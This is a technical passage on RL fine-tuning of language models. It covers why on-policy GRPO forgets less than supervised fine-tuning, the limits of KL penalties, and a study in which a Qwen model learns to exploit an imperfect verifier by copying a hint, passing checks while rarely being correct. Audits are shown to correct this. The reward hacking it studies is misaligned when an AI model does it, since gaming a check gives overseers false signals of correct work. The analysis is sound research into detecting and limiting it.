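A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't always move far from where it started. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit KL penalty for GRPO. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks to measure how much earlier ability they had lost. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less.

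Forgetting followed KL(ρ||π), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In an image-recognition experiment small enough to train to convergence, it explained 96%, compared with 93% for KL(π||ρ), the direction used in the usual penalty. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

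In the image experiment, the network had to name any even digit for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one, so many policies were perfect. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the original network's output and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Forgetting depended on which distribution the network learned, and reinforcement learning happened to find one close to the original.

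They trace this to on-policy data, meaning the model learns from its own current responses. A version that trained only on the model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad answers from other sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly credits on-policy data rather than choices such as the KL term. Data from the initial policy alone wasn't enough, but refreshing the data every epoch substantially reduced forgetting.

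A short calculation shows why this is plausible for pass-or-fail tasks. Let p be the probability that ρ passes, and let ρ_pass be ρ restricted to its passing answers and rescaled. For any policy q that always passes,

KL(q||ρ) = KL(q||ρ_pass) + log(1/p).

The nearest perfect policy is therefore ρ_pass, at a distance of log(1/p). This distance is 0.51 nats if the pretrained model already passes 60% of the time, and 4.6 nats if it passes 1% of the time. Sampling from ρ and keeping the answers that pass gives samples from ρ_pass, which is why training on the model's own successes tends to lead to that policy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest perfect policy.

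One condition is that the available policies form a convex set, so that a mixture of any two is also available. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this. Even a table of softmax scores can behave differently under plain gradient ascent. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.1. The perfect policy nearest the starting one keeps the correct answers at 2 to 1. Gradient ascent raises the score of the likelier one faster, and by the time the policy answers correctly 99% of the time, the odds are about 4 to 1. So training tends to stay close to the starting policy, but this depends on the update rule. The loss of diversity in reasoning models is consistent with departures from the nearest perfect policy.

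The theorem also does not protect against a single high-scoring exploit. In the running example, G has the highest learned reward, so the only policy with the maximum reward always answers G. This makes the closest optimal policy also the worst one. On-policy sampling may delay the discovery of G because ρ rarely produces it, but this is an effect of exploration and no longer helps once G appears in a batch. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study learned rewards with such flaws or models at the largest scale.

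### How far and in which direction

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what happens when an automatic check accepts every correct answer but also some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The check gives hacks and correct answers the same reward, so the total acceptance rate can rise while the share of correct answers falls.

Their analysis gives the fixed-prior penalty a precise but limited role. Let p be the acceptance rate and K the divergence KL(π||ρ), averaged over prompts. Exact gradient ascent on p − βK never lowers that quantity. If training starts at ρ, where K = 0, then at any later time

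p_now − βK ≥ p_start, so K ≤ (p_now − p_start)/β ≤ (1 − p_start)/β.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can then differ from its value under ρ by at most √(K/2).

This limits reward hacking, but the guarantee is weak at ordinary values of β. Suppose ρ is correct 30% of the time, produces a hack 30% of the time and fails the check the other 40%. At β = 0.1, the limit on K is 4 nats, which makes √(K/2) 1.41. This bound rules out nothing, because a probability can't change by more than 1. β would have to be 20 to guarantee that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points. At that strength, even the optimal policy would raise the acceptance rate only from 60% to about 61%.

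The bound also applies in both directions. If we swap the labels, so that the accepted answers we called correct are the hacks and vice versa, the check returns the same rewards, and the reference policy and every update stay the same. Training that reduced hacks under the first labelling would therefore reduce correct answers under the second. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method relying only on the check's results can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. A KL penalty adds no information about correctness, and it can even increase hacking. If the check accepts both the correct answer and the hack, and the policy has come to favour the correct answer more than ρ does, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the hack.

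They tested the wider problem on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could pass by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the model passed the check 99.4% of the time but was correct only 2.2% of the time.

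If the model had kept the equal odds in its fine-tuning data, about half of its accepted answers would have been correct. Both the KL-penalized optimum and the nearest perfect policy would preserve those odds, because correct and copied answers earn the same reward. Actual training instead moved the model almost entirely to copying, perhaps because copying is easier to learn than applying the rules. The experiment compared training with and without a correction for hacks, so it doesn't measure how much a KL penalty would have helped.

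That correction used audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The model was correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. Although the task is artificial and the audits were accurate, they supplied the information about correctness that the reference policy lacks.

The impossibility result concerns guarantees across every possible labelling, so a fixed prior can still work well on a particular task. A fixed prior is effective against G because the pretrained model almost never writes garbled text, so in that case the rare outputs are also the bad ones. In the digit task, the starting policy had learned to produce hacks as often as correct answers, so staying close to it did not favor correct answers over hacks.
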